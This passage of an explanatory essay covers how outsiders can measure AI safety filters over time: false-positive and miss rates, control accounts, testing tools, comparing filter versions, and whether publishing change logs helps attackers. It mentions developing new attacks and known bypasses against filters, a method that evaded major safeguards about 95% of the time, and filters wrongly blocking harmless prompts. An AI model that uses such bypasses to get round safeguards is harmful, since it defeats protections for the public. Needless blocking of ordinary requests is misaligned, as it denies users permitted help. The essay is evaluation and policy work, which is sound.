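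Almost a year later, OpenAI had not kept its most specific promise. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the adult option, after repeated delays, still had no launch date in September 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened other limits. CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards in August. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reports that in October the company announced new limits on weapons information, some of which apply to users of any age.

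These announcements therefore document that OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions, but not that loosening any of them let harm back in. They include no before-and-after figures for any relaxed restriction. OpenAI's Community Safety Report, promised for 2027, could include some.

OpenAI has released one result on whether a safety change makes ChatGPT worse for ordinary users. In 2026 it gave ChatGPT safety summaries to help it recognise risks that emerge over time. In internal tests of everyday chats, OpenAI found the responses "broadly comparable" with and without the summaries, and users had no meaningful preference. This suggests most people would notice little difference, but the average preference would hardly change even if ChatGPT intervened needlessly in one chat in a thousand.

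### Measuring a filter from outside

An outsider can build a fixed set of prompts and rerun it on a schedule. Suppose a researcher sends 500 harmless prompts that look somewhat dangerous and 300 that the provider's policy plainly forbids. In June the filter blocks 100 of the harmless prompts and 297 of the forbidden ones. In December it blocks 40 of the harmless prompts and again 297 of the forbidden ones. The filter now clearly makes fewer wrong blocks on prompts of this kind.

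The result for misses is much weaker. Three misses in 300 are consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, so the rate could have doubled unnoticed. Plainly forbidden prompts are also the last ones a loosened filter would let through. The researcher should add publicly known bypasses and forbidden requests closer to the boundary, and spend some time developing new attacks. If the provider no longer offers the June version, the researcher can't tell whether a new attack would have worked on it.

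With monthly comparisons, some apparent changes will be due to chance, so the researcher should repeat the test before publishing a surprising result.

Running the test can itself change the results, because OpenAI may add checks to accounts that repeatedly send risky requests. A second account that sends only the harmless prompts provides a control. If blocks on those prompts rise for the first account but not the second, the account's history is the likely reason. User settings can also affect the results. OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT* describes an option that makes the model more cautious about topics such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay.

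Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* explains how to automatically send dangerous and harmless prompts to Google's filter. It also warns that in one setup, when the filter blocks the model's answer, the block appears as a provider error and the usual test for a block never runs. A researcher who discarded errors would undercount the answers the filter blocked.

Filters that anyone can download are easier to compare, because a researcher can keep old versions indefinitely. Meta, for example, has released several versions of its Llama Guard filter. A researcher can run two of them on the same prompts, count how many decisions change from block to allow and from allow to block, and develop new attacks against both. Meta has changed the list of harm categories between versions, so the comparison should use only categories that both versions cover. Otherwise the researcher could mistake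 a change of policy for a change in the classifier.

OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-safeguard makes it easier to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the classifier. Nolan (2025) explains in *OpenAI's new safety tools* that this classifier reads a written policy and applies it, so a business can change the rules without retraining. A researcher can compare an old and a new policy on the same model to measure the effect of the rules, then compare the smaller and larger models under one policy to measure the effect of the classifier. Each prompt needs several runs because the model's decisions may vary.

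### Secrecy and disclosure

Openness also helps attackers. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, told Nolan that releasing gpt-oss-safeguard would make it easier to find ways around it and similar filters. Attacks developed on open models sometimes work on closed ones too. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected short-term harm but stronger defences in the long run. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, thought determined attackers would succeed anyway. He and his colleagues had recently come across a method that got past the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

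Trager's argument works best for filters against casual misuse. A filter against biological weapons exists largely to slow determined attackers, so information that saves them a few weeks could matter.

These experts were discussing the release of a whole classifier, which reveals far more than a change log does. The risk from a log depends on how detailed it is. If a company announces that its biology filter now allows questions about protein purification, an attacker learns to try disguising harmful requests as such questions. If it announces that the filter's misses on 2,000 fresh attacks rose from 40 to 44, an attacker learns almost nothing useful. A large rise might attract attackers, but the company could delay publishing that figure until it had fixed the problem. The need for secrecy therefore justifies withholding examples of successful attacks, but it is a poor reason to withhold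 both error rates.

Government testers could examine the details in confidence, including the old and new versions and every attack that works on only one of them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's filter before and after the June bypass patch, but the public has only Anthropic's brief account, and readers can't tell from it whether the patch made the filter stronger or weaker. A short statement from the testers, listing the versions, the hours spent and any attack that worked only on the new version, would be much more informative. Such a statement could also have confirmed or corrected Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 was as robust as its predecessor.

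The main laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, do not specifically require a company to publish its filter's false-positive rate or miss rate after a patch. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier AI developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A company that loosens a filter between model releases may therefore not have to report the change publicly unless it counts as a substantial modification of the model.
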